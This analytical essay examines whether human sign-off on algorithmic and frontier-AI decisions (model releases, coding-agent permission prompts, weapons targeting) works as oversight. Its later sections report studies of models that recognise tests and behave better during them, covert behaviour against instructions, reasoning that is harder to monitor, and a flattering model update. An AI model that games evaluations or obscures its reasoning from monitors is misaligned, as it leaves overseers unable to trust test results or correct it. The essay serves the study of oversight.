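| Interface | Help people use the system | A tax adviser enters a client's details and explains the result |

Only some of these roles require power over the result. Someone who corrects errors must be able to change the result. Someone who explains a decision must understand it but needn't be able to change it, and someone there to take the blame needs no power at all. Crootof and colleagues suspect that many people who review algorithms today are mainly stand-ins. They want lawmakers to state which role they intend, since otherwise nobody can tell whether adding a person worked. They also warn that professionals who want to protect their jobs may claim they are needed to catch errors.

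Michigan's unemployment agency used software called MIDAS that accused people of fraud and began taking money from their wages and tax refunds without any human involvement. An audit later found that 93% of these accusations were wrong, compared with 44% of the accusations that a person had reviewed. After a lawsuit, the state promised to involve a person in every fraud decision. The reviewers probably corrected many errors, although the cases they saw may have differed from the rest. But 44% is still a terrible error rate, so if the promise did much good, it probably also did so by slowing the accusations down and giving people someone to argue with.

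### Delay and the written record

A checkpoint causes delay, which can be useful even if the reviewer approves everything. If a programmer takes five seconds to answer each permission prompt, a coding agent can carry out at most 720 approved actions an hour, which limits how much damage it can do before anyone notices a problem. Delaying a model release gives outside testers more time to find faults. However, a fixed waiting period like Anthropic's has the same effect without a reviewer. Delay also slows harmless actions as much as dangerous ones.

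The written record keeps some of its value even when the sign-off is a formality. The tests that OpenAI's staff run for their report can reveal faults, and investigators can use the report later, even if the CEO approved the model without reading it. American railway regulations, as Crootof and colleagues describe them, require companies to log hazards and write down their assumptions about how people will perform. The companies can then check those assumptions against experience, even if no one ever rejected a design because of them.

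People who know that nobody will read a report have little reason to write a good one. They may copy the last report and change the date. An outside reader, or a rule that specifies the tests, can keep up the quality when the official reviewer doesn't. The choice of what to record matters too. Polish counsellors had to justify only the profiles they changed, so the system collected no reasons for more than 99% of its results.

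### Care taken before the review

A team may fix a fault because it expects the reviewer to find it. Suppose the fix takes *f* days, a refusal would delay the team by *d* days, and the reviewer catches such faults with probability *c*. If the team cares only about lost time, it should fix the fault when

*c* × *d* > *f*

If the fix takes two days and a refusal would cause a 30-day delay, the reviewer needs to catch only about 7% of such faults to make the fix worthwhile. Even a reviewer as weak as the testers in Anthropic's experiment, who caught 13.6% of dangerous commands, could encourage a good deal of care. If the fix takes ten days, the reviewer would need to catch a third of the faults.

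If the team expects no refusals, *c* is zero and this reason for care disappears, as seems to have happened at the plants in Gujarat before the researchers changed the audits. A reviewer who never refuses may still be effective for a while, because teams that fear a refusal fix their faults first. But new employees never see a refusal and will eventually stop expecting one. An occasional refusal keeps staff expecting more, and so does a planted fault, if the reviewer catches it and the staff hear about it. OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra may therefore make later models safer, if its teams now believe that a model can miss its launch date for exceeding its authorization.

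### Skills that approval doesn't preserve

People who approve a machine's work can lose the ability to do it themselves. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes the crash of Air France Flight 447, which killed 228 people in 2009. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, so the autopilot stopped working and left the pilots in control. One of the junior pilots raised the nose, and the plane stalled (its wings no longer produced enough lift). The pilots had enough height to recover by pointing the nose down, which is basic flying knowledge, but the plane hit the Atlantic less than four and a half minutes after the sensors froze.

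The two junior pilots had spent most of their flying hours in Airbus aircraft, where pilots do more monitoring than flying. Elish reports that lost skill may have been a main reason they didn't recover from the stall, which would mean that monitoring the autopilot hadn't prepared them to take over from it.

Reviewers can keep a skill by practising it, even if they never refuse anything. An evaluator who judges a model's test results before reading an AI system's analysis gets practice even if the two always agree, while one who only signs the analysis gets almost none. The American railway rules address this problem by requiring designers to keep the operator actively involved for at least 30 minutes at a time. At an AI company, losing the skill would be particularly dangerous if models wrote most of the safety analysis, because staff would need it to notice that a model had manipulated the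 evidence.

### Spreading the power to refuse

A harmful order is harder to carry out if it needs many people's cooperation. Suppose each person has a 10% chance of refusing a clearly harmful order, independently of the others. An order that needs one person's cooperation succeeds 90% of the time. If it needs all *n* people to cooperate, the chance is 0.9 to the power of *n*, which is about 35% for ten people and 12% for 20. If copies of one AI model replaced those 20 people, they would probably all make the same choice, and the chance could return to about 90%.

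*A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (Schmitz and Bryson, 2025) makes a similar argument about government. Drawing on the political theorist Bernardo Zacka, Schmitz and Bryson argue that officials' differing moral outlooks help keep institutions stable, partly because some officials will question instructions or report wrongdoing. They worry that AI could reduce this variety and leave bureaucracies less able to resist extreme policies, even ones adopted through legitimate channels.

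This protection can work even when reviewers are very poor at catching errors. An employee who would never notice a flaw in a safety test can still recognise an order to hide the result. The protection also doesn't require regular refusals, since such orders are rare. An officer in Petrov's position during the 1983 false alarm might face only one such decision in a career. But some people must be willing to refuse, because extra signatures are no obstacle to a leader who knows that everyone will sign anything. Even then, involving more people creates witnesses. At least 200 Anthropic employees can read its Risk Reports without redactions, for example, so the company would have trouble keeping a badly dishonest report secret.

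The calculation exaggerates the protection, because people do not decide independently. An employee who sees ten colleagues comply is less likely to refuse, and a threat of dismissal affects everyone at once. Officials who can refuse to comply can also block lawful policies that they merely dislike. Schmitz and Bryson accept that, in practice, carrying out legislation faithfully trades off against preserving the stability that independent-minded officials provide.

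### How people judge decisions with and without a human

Green didn't measure how the public responds to human review. Other researchers have, with mixed results.

The clearest positive result comes from *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Yurrita, Verma and colleagues, 2025). The researchers studied software for finding illegal holiday rentals, based on a system proposed in Amsterdam. They interviewed 21 people who rent out their homes, then had 223 other people each read one of eight versions of a scenario. In half the versions, the AI's result alone led to a warning letter. In the others, a civil servant considered the result and decided whether to send the letter.

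Participants thought the decision-maker was more able and more benevolent when a civil servant was involved. On a scale from −3 to 3, average benevolence was −0.49 with the civil servant and −1.68 without, so the process still seemed unkind with a person involved, but less so. Fairness ratings were also about 1.25 points higher on a seven-point scale. This seems to be because people saw more ability and integrity in the decision-maker, though the tests of this explanation were exploratory.

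Nearly all the interviewees had wanted the decision to depend on whether the owner had broken clear rules. In the experiment, however, using fixed rules instead of probabilities made no significant difference by itself to the software's perceived integrity. Neither did using camera footage instead of public records. Participants who agreed with the rental policy rated integrity slightly higher, so the ratings partly reflect their opinion of the policy.

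Two earlier studies, one by Yurrita's own group, found no significant difference in perceived fairness between full automation and AI decisions supervised by a person. In the new study, the person made the final decision with the AI's advice. Yurrita and colleagues think this may explain the different results, but they also changed how they measured people's views.

*Balancing Automation and Discretion* (Aljuneidi, Heuten and colleagues, 2026) tested both arrangements and full automation with 43 people at a simulated public-service kiosk. Each person renewed an identity card and applied for social housing. The measurements showed no significant effects, but with about 14 people per arrangement, the study could have missed small or moderate differences. In interviews, participants valued human involvement but wanted it to be meaningful rather than symbolic. They also wanted to explain their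 circumstances before the decision and to have help with appeals afterwards.

Who makes a decision may affect its perceived legitimacy less than other features of the process do. Crootof and colleagues cite a study in which people saw a legal decision as less legitimate the more AI was involved. But the source of the data, whether gathered for that decision or compiled by a third party, had a far larger effect.

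In the holiday rental experiment, participants knew that a civil servant would use their own judgment, but not how often the civil servant disagreed with the AI. An agency whose staff approved everything could give the public the same description and might win the same trust. This supports Green's worry about legitimation, although people might withdraw their trust if they learned how rarely staff disagreed. Researchers could test this by telling some participants that staff change only 0.58% of results, as in Poland.

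### Whether acceptance can be a harm

If people accept a system because they wrongly believe someone checks it, they are less likely to appeal, demand outside tests or oppose its use. The review then protects the system from scrutiny that might have improved it. It also deceives people, which is wrong even if every decision is correct.

Defenders of human review can reply that a fair procedure is valuable in itself. A defendant may reasonably want a judge to listen and give reasons, even if the judge would always choose the same sentence as the software. Jotwell, a website where legal scholars review new work, discusses a version of this argument by Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson. On this view, whoever judges others in a democracy should also be subject to the law being applied, and software doesn't qualify because, unlike a judge, it could never be a defendant.

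This reply is convincing when the reviewer really considers the case. Such a reviewer may still be useful even if they agree with the machine every time. But the reply can't justify an empty review, because a person who spends 20 seconds on a name has neither listened nor given reasons. The procedure's worth depends on the reviewer's attention, so an agency that advertises human review without providing it gains acceptance it hasn't earned.

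The reply also applies only weakly to much of frontier AI. Nobody's dignity is at stake when a programmer approves a command to run a test. A model release can affect millions of people, but the executive who approves it doesn't hear from them individually. The closest equivalent to a hearing would be to publish the reasons for a release and let outsiders object before it happens, but an internal sign-off doesn't require this.

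### The moral crumple zone

A named person who signs off on a result can be held accountable for it, even if they never catch an error. Investigators know whom to question, and the person has a reason to be careful. Schmitz and Bryson argue that accountability requires someone who responds to penalties, such as the loss of a job or of liberty. Anthropic's classifier caught far more dangerous commands than the testers did, but it can't be held accountable in this sense because punishing it would have no useful effect.

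However, the blame may fall on someone who could have done little to prevent the harm. Elish calls such a person a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In an automated system, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and its designers.

Her main example besides Flight 447 is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, and more than a third of the uranium core melted. Early newspaper headlines blamed human error. The operators did make the accident worse, but they were acting on wrong information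 from the plant, and its managers had ignored a recurring fault in the filters.

Coverage of Flight 447 also concentrated on the pilots. Airbus already knew that ice could block the sensors and had begun replacing them, but had not yet done so on that plane. When the plane's angle became extreme, the computer rejected the readings as invalid and the stall warning stopped. The warning started again whenever a pilot lowered the nose, which was the correct action.

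Operators don't always take the blame. In the 1980s, the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine gave several patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer. Elish points out that the accidents became public only after months of investigation had traced the fault to the manufacturer, and that the technicians could not see the malfunction. A crumple zone is more likely after a sudden, widely reported accident in which someone was visibly in a position to act.

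By the standard Crootof and colleagues give, it is fair to blame a person who had the power, information, judgment and time to make the final decision. When one of these is missing and the person is still held responsible, accountability becomes a moral crumple zone. The CEO of an AI company can fairly answer for a release, since the CEO can demand more tests and postpone the launch. A programmer who approves a script after seeing only its name lacks the information, and shouldn't bear all the blame for what it does. A programmer who turned off every prompt to save time has a weaker excuse, though the company also chose to offer that setting.

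Blaming the operator for an accident can leave its cause in place. The US Navy destroyer *John S. McCain* had a collision after a confusing touchscreen system transferred steering control without the helmsmen realising. The Navy charged the captain with homicide, then committed nearly half a billion dollars to installing a modified version of the same system on its destroyers.

Schmitz and Bryson call the opposite failure an ethics sink, a structure in which responsibility disappears because nobody can attribute it to a person. Asking for more signatures can create one if every signer assumes another has done the checking. To avoid this, a company could assign each signer a specific question, such as whether the tests were sound or whether the remaining risk was acceptable.

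Dividing responsibility this way still requires knowing what each signer could have done. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) points out that human review often fails for reasons outside the reviewer's control, and argues that the law should consider how the review was designed when it assigns responsibility. Companies could help by recording what the reviewer saw and how long they had to decide. After an accident, investigators could then tell whether the reviewer was careless or had no real chance of noticing the danger.

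## How frontier AI differs from a risk score as a thing to review

A Polish job counsellor had about four minutes to approve one profile. OpenAI spent nearly four weeks on GPT-6 Astra, and whoever approved the release had reports from several teams. Such differences make human review of a model release more useful in some ways than in the public-sector studies, and less useful in others. They often have a different effect when a programmer approves commands or an officer approves targets.

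### Number of decisions and time for each

An AI company decides on a handful of major models a year. A four-week review at 40 hours a week would give a reviewer 160 hours, or 2,400 times the counsellor's four minutes. Reviewers can treat each decision as unusual because they don't have hundreds of routine cases to get through, but they also get little practice.

One approval covers everything people later do with the model, though. If the model answers a billion requests, 160 hours of review comes to less than a thousandth of a second per request. That can still be enough to catch faults that appear often, because every copy of a model has the same weights, so a dangerous skill found in testing is present in the model every customer uses. Any test before release will probably miss a fault that appears in one conversation in ten million.

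A programmer who answers permission prompts is worse off than the counsellor because they get dozens of requests in a session and have seconds for each. Military decisions vary in time and volume. A missile warning officer has minutes but may never see a real attack, while the officers who described Lavender said they spent 20 seconds on each name and handled dozens a day.

### Whether errors come to light

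Programmers who approve a bad command often get the feedback that Polish counsellors lacked, because a missing folder, for example, soon stops their work. But a command that copies a password to an outside server may leave no visible sign.

Release errors vary just as much in how easily they are discovered. Users noticed within days that the April 2025 update of GPT-4o flattered them. If a model helps someone plan an attack, the attacker has every reason to hide that help, and investigators may never learn which model was used. With weapons, whether an error is discovered depends largely on who the victim is. The Patriot crews soon learned of their mistakes because they had shot down allied aircraft, but a man whom an army wrongly marked as a militant may still be listed as one in its records after his death.

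### Size and reversibility of the harm

Greater potential harm makes catching an error more valuable, but it doesn't help the reviewer catch more errors. Suppose a reviewer has a 10% chance of catching a fault that would otherwise kill 1,000 people. Review then saves 100 lives on average, so a catch rate that would make review nearly pointless in a job centre could easily justify it for a frontier model. But that rate still leaves 900 expected deaths, which is a reason not to rely on the reviewer alone.

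Once a company has published a model's weights, it can't withdraw the model, so the review before release is the last one that can stop it. Publishing weights is as irreversible as a military strike, whereas programmers can undo most of an AI agent's actions.

### What the reviewer knows that the machine does not

The counsellors could see that a jobseeker was homeless, which the questionnaire left out. A programmer has a similar advantage, because only the programmer knows what "clean up" was supposed to mean. An officer who can call a second radar station has one too.

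An executive has much less of this outside knowledge. Nearly everything the executive knows about the model comes from tests that employees designed, ran and summarised. The executive does know who will have access, what safeguards the company can afford and what rivals already sell, all of which affect the risk. But the model may have information that the executive lacks, such as whether a conversation looks like a test.

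### Who the reviewer works for

The user of a coding agent usually works for one of the developer's customers and gains nothing from approving a bad command. A soldier works for the army that bought the weapon. The executive who approves a release works for the company that built the model, as do most of the people who write the evidence for that decision.

Working for the maker can also affect what a reviewer chooses to find out. In *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026), participants reviewed loans using an AI system's predictions of who would default. When explanations revealed that the system penalised non-white or female borrowers, participants were more likely to override its most profitable recommendation. When their bonuses depended on repayment, they still asked for the predictions but avoided the explanations. This avoidance faded if the explanations seemed purely financial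 or the borrowers' demographics were hidden, which suggests that participants were avoiding an uncomfortable fact rather than the effort of reading.

An executive might likewise avoid commissioning a test whose result would make a launch hard to defend. A safety framework that lists the required tests in advance offers some protection, because the executive then can't skip one without visibly breaking the framework.

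### One score or a body of evidence

A counsellor who doubted a profile could only compare it with their own impression of the jobseeker. A release committee can check whether test results contradict each other, ask how staff ran the tests, and order more. For GPT-6 Astra, for example, the committee could have compared OpenAI's claim about the model's alignment with what the UK AI Security Institute saw in simulations, if it had received those results in time.

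The signer may not read all this, so whoever writes the summary decides which contradictions the signer learns about. Permission prompts and missile warnings are more like a risk score, because the reviewer sees one line of text or one symbol.

The table compares each kind of sign-off with the review of risk scores in the public-sector studies. "More" means the difference makes human review more useful.

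| Difference | Model release | Agent action | Weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of decisions | More: a few a year | Less: dozens in a session | More for missile warnings; similar for target lists |
| Time for each | More: days or weeks | Less: seconds | Less: seconds or minutes |
| Errors come to light | Somewhat more | More: often the same day | More for friendly fire and false alarms; similar for wrong targets |
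| Size and reversibility of harm | More: each catch is worth far more | More for the few irreversible actions | More: a strike can't be undone |
| Reviewer's own knowledge | Less: mostly from staff reports | More: knows what was meant | More if there is independent data |
| Reviewer works for the maker | Less: yes | More: usually not | Similar: superiors want the system used |
| Amount of evidence | More: many tests | Similar: one command | Similar: a symbol or a name |
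| Model may recognise a test | Less: good results mean less | Little effect on a real command | Less if a frontier model is involved |

The entries can't simply be added up. Four weeks of careful reading do little good if the test results are misleading, and a programmer who knows exactly what a request meant still has to read the command.

### Models that recognise a test

A risk score gives the same result for the same answers whether or not anyone is checking it, but a frontier model may behave differently when something about the situation indicates a test. Researchers use the term "evaluation awareness" for the ability to tell a test from real use. Volkswagen's diesel cars are a well-known comparison from outside AI. Their software detected emissions tests and ran the full pollution controls only during them. Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software deliberately, whereas a language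 model can learn to tell the difference from its training data without anyone intending it.

There is good evidence that models can distinguish tests from ordinary prompts. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined six models with a linear probe, a simple statistical tool that looks for a pattern in a model's internal activity. Given one test prompt and one ordinary prompt, the probe would pick out the test more than 70% of the time in every model, compared with 50% for a guess. This shows that the information is present inside the models, but it doesn't show that they act on it.

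How models use the information is less clear. In 2025 Apollo Research and OpenAI trained two OpenAI models not to act covertly against their instructions. Covert behaviour fell sharply in tests, but the trained models also mentioned more often that they might be in a test. Further experiments indicated that recognising the test caused some of the good behaviour, so the improvement may be smaller in real use than in tests.

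Some newer results seem to conflict with the earlier one, though the difference may be due to the models and behaviours tested. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a 2026 study by Knecht and colleagues, who found that when reasoning models say they are being tested, this has little effect on what they do. It also cites Nayan and colleagues, who found that recognising a test, acting on that recognition and controlling it are separate abilities. A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it, so an evaluator who counts only the mentions can underestimate how often the model recognises tests.

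The effect on a release decision can be large. If a model misbehaves in none of 1,000 independent tests, an evaluator can normally be 95% confident that it misbehaves less than 0.3% of the time. But if the model recognises a share *q* of the tests and always behaves well in those, only *n* × (1 − *q*) of the *n* tests give any information about real use.

| Tests recognised | Informative tests out of 1,000 | Misbehaviour rate that no failures can rule out |
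|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | Above 0.3% |
| 90% | 100 | Above 3% |
| 99% | 10 | Above 26% |

The evaluator doesn't know *q*, so running more tests of the same kind may not help. OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra never attacked the surrounding security systems is much stronger evidence if the model mostly failed to recognise those tests. Bad results are informative either way, because they show that the model can misbehave. Evaluation awareness therefore mainly weakens the evidence for approving a model.

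*A Calibrated Instrument* reports, citing a 2026 Anthropic document, that an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation. The evaluator was right not to present an uninformative result as a pass, but a company still has to decide how to treat a missing assessment. If it treats the absence as neutral, a model that is very good at recognising tests could face less evidence against its release than one that is bad at recognising them.

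Researchers have a partial remedy for models that behave differently when tested. Hua and colleagues, in 2025 work that *A Calibrated Instrument* also describes, trained a model to do this, then adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved in the test as it did with real users. Evaluators need access to the model's internals to use this method, and a company may not give that to outsiders. They can also compare test results with monitoring of real use, much as measurements on the road exposed Volkswagen's emissions cheating. For a frontier model, this means monitoring it during limited internal use, when it can already do some harm.

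### When a model's reasoning is harder to monitor

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a person or a second model can read it for signs of deception or an unapproved plan. This gives reviewers evidence that test scores don't contain. For example, a model may answer a test question correctly while its reasoning shows that it considered breaking a rule.

OpenAI has acknowledged that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor. That makes test recognition a bigger problem, because written reasoning is one of the main places an evaluator might notice it. If a new model mentions tests less often than its predecessor, a committee that sees only the lower number can't tell whether the model recognises fewer tests or its reasoning reveals less.

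Human reviewers then have to rely more on the AI's actions. That is easier when reviewing a coding agent, whose commands are visible even if its reasons aren't, than when reviewing a model release, where the committee has to predict behaviour in situations nobody has tested. Anthropic hides the agent's explanations from its auto mode classifier, so for some purposes a reviewer may be better off not seeing them.

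### An experiment on AI-written reasons

A release committee reads arguments as well as numbers, and AI may increasingly help write those arguments. The best evidence on how people respond to AI-written reasons comes from *The Narrative AI Advantage* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025). The paper reports an experiment in which 228 people screened entries to a global health competition run by MIT Solve, a programme that funds social projects.

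Seventy-two experts and 156 students or recent graduates decided whether each of 48 proposals should go on to the next round, with a timer counting down two and a half minutes per proposal. They judged some proposals alone and others with a recommendation from OpenAI's GPT-4, shown either by itself or with a short written reason. Three of the five criteria were factual, such as whether a prototype existed. The other two were matters of judgment, such as whether the proposal was good enough to merit an outside reviewer's time.

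People who couldn't see GPT-4's recommendation agreed with it on 54% of decisions. Agreement was 73% when people saw only the recommendation and 75% when they also saw a reason, so most of the increase came from the recommendation. The reason mattered for only one kind of decision.

| GPT-4's recommendation | Agreed when working alone | With a bare recommendation | With a written reason |
|---|---|---|---|
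| Accept | 78% | 88% | 88% |
| Reject on a factual criterion | 59% | 82% | 79% |
| Reject on a matter of judgment | 24% | 44% | 56% |

Experts and non-experts responded similarly. Participants who clicked around more were more likely to override a rejection made on factual grounds when they had GPT-4's reason for it, perhaps because they were checking the reason against the proposal. This pattern did not appear for rejections on matters of judgment, where the application may contain nothing to settle the question.

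Versions of the study differ on whether people given reasons did better than people working alone. In a conference version, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), Lane and colleagues reported that both groups with AI did better than people working alone. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, quotes a newer version in which only the bare recommendations improved decisions, while the written reasons suppressed "productive overrides", where people rightly reject bad advice. In all versions, the reasons increased compliance but did not improve decisions more than a bare recommendation did.

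A safety report also mixes facts with judgment. A reader can check the logs to see whether a model completed a cyberattack, but the release depends on a judgment about whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If the result carries over, fluent AI-written prose would have the most influence on that judgment, which reviewers are least able to check.

There are good reasons to doubt that the effect carries over fully. A committee has weeks instead of two and a half minutes, and Lane and Boussioux's working-paper abstract (2025) links the effect to the high mental load of rapid screening. The experiment also found no extra effect from giving reasons when GPT-4 recommended acceptance, as a developer's safety report usually would. Reviewers already accepted most of those proposals, which left less room for an effect, but the experiment still doesn't show that AI-written reasons would push a committee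 towards release.

Other studies partly fill this gap. Marusich and Dhooghe's *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found in a large experiment that written explanations made people rely on AI more, whether it was right or wrong, with no meaningful change in accuracy. Expertise may matter more than it did at MIT Solve. HospiMedica International's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* (2026) describes research on skin disease that found the benefits and risks of explanations varied with the user's expertise.

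AI advice may also make people less willing to admit that they don't know. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) ran five experiments with 3,132 people in *AI advice suppresses people’s willingness to say “I don’t know”*, using difficult questions chosen so that the AI's advice was wrong. Participants could always decline to answer, but almost none did when AI advice was available. They were right about a third as often as people without AI and nearly twice as confident. Rewards for accuracy helped only partly. AI advice is normally wrong much less often, so the loss of accuracy would usually be smaller. But "we don't know yet" is often the correct answer about a new model, and a committee that stops saying so will approve models it should have delayed.

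### The case for carrying the finding over

Green's evidence is about people, and reviewers of frontier models have the same limits on attention as anyone else. They defer to confident advice, especially on specialised material, and accept what they are shown more easily than they notice what is missing. A longer report may make this worse, because readers depend more on the summary. Training and seniority do not prevent this either, since the Patriot crews were trained professionals and the experts at MIT Solve followed the AI's reasons about as readily as the students did.

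Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon argue that as AI systems become more reliable, motivating people to check them becomes harder and more expensive. Their research is presented in the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *When better AI makes oversight harder*. For example, if a check takes $10 worth of effort, always finds the fault, and earns a reward only when there is one, the reward must be at least $1,000 for checking to be worthwhile when one item in 100 is faulty, and at least $10,000 when one in 1,000 is.

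Green's worry about staff who must check a tool that outperforms them applies more strongly to frontier AI. Reviewers may be checking work in cybersecurity or mathematics that few of them could have done at all.

A company can have plenty of data and still weigh it badly. OpenAI released the flattering GPT-4o update even though some testers had doubts about it.

### The case against

A clerk reviewing a risk score has to decide whether one prediction is right, usually with less information than the algorithm had. A release committee judges whether there is enough evidence that a system is safe, and it can order more. For example, OpenAI had experts attack real software with GPT-6 Astra, and no caseworker could do anything comparable with a family's risk score.

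A committee can also divide the work, with one specialist spending two weeks on the biological tests while another looks for mistakes in the monitoring. Limited attention is then much less of a problem. Green's evidence can't show that such a review fails, because he excluded institutional review from his finding and recommended something like it as the remedy.

The record gives this view some support. Developers blocked, delayed or restricted nine of the 35 models counted earlier, while Polish counsellors changed fewer than one profile in 100. Intervening more often doesn't prove that reviewers catch a larger share of faults, but OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because of specific faults it had found in testing, which is what a working checkpoint should do.

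This account is convincing for the specialists but less so for the person who signs, who at OpenAI is the CEO and not the advisory group that studies the evidence. The CEO's decision is roughly as good as the group's if the CEO nearly always follows its advice, but a decision made after an hour with a summary is more like the clerk's than four weeks of review would suggest. The group's recommendations are unpublished, so outsiders can't tell which description is closer.

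A company could test this disagreement by planting a serious error in several old safety reports, such as a test that measured the wrong version of a model, and giving each report to reviewers who hadn't seen it before. Some reviewers would get the report as employees wrote it and others would get an AI system's redraft, and all of them would have several days to read it. If most reviewers found the error in both, the comparison with the clerk would look weak. If they missed it mainly in the AI redraft, the result from MIT Solve would apply even to people with plenty of time. No AI company is known to have published such a test.
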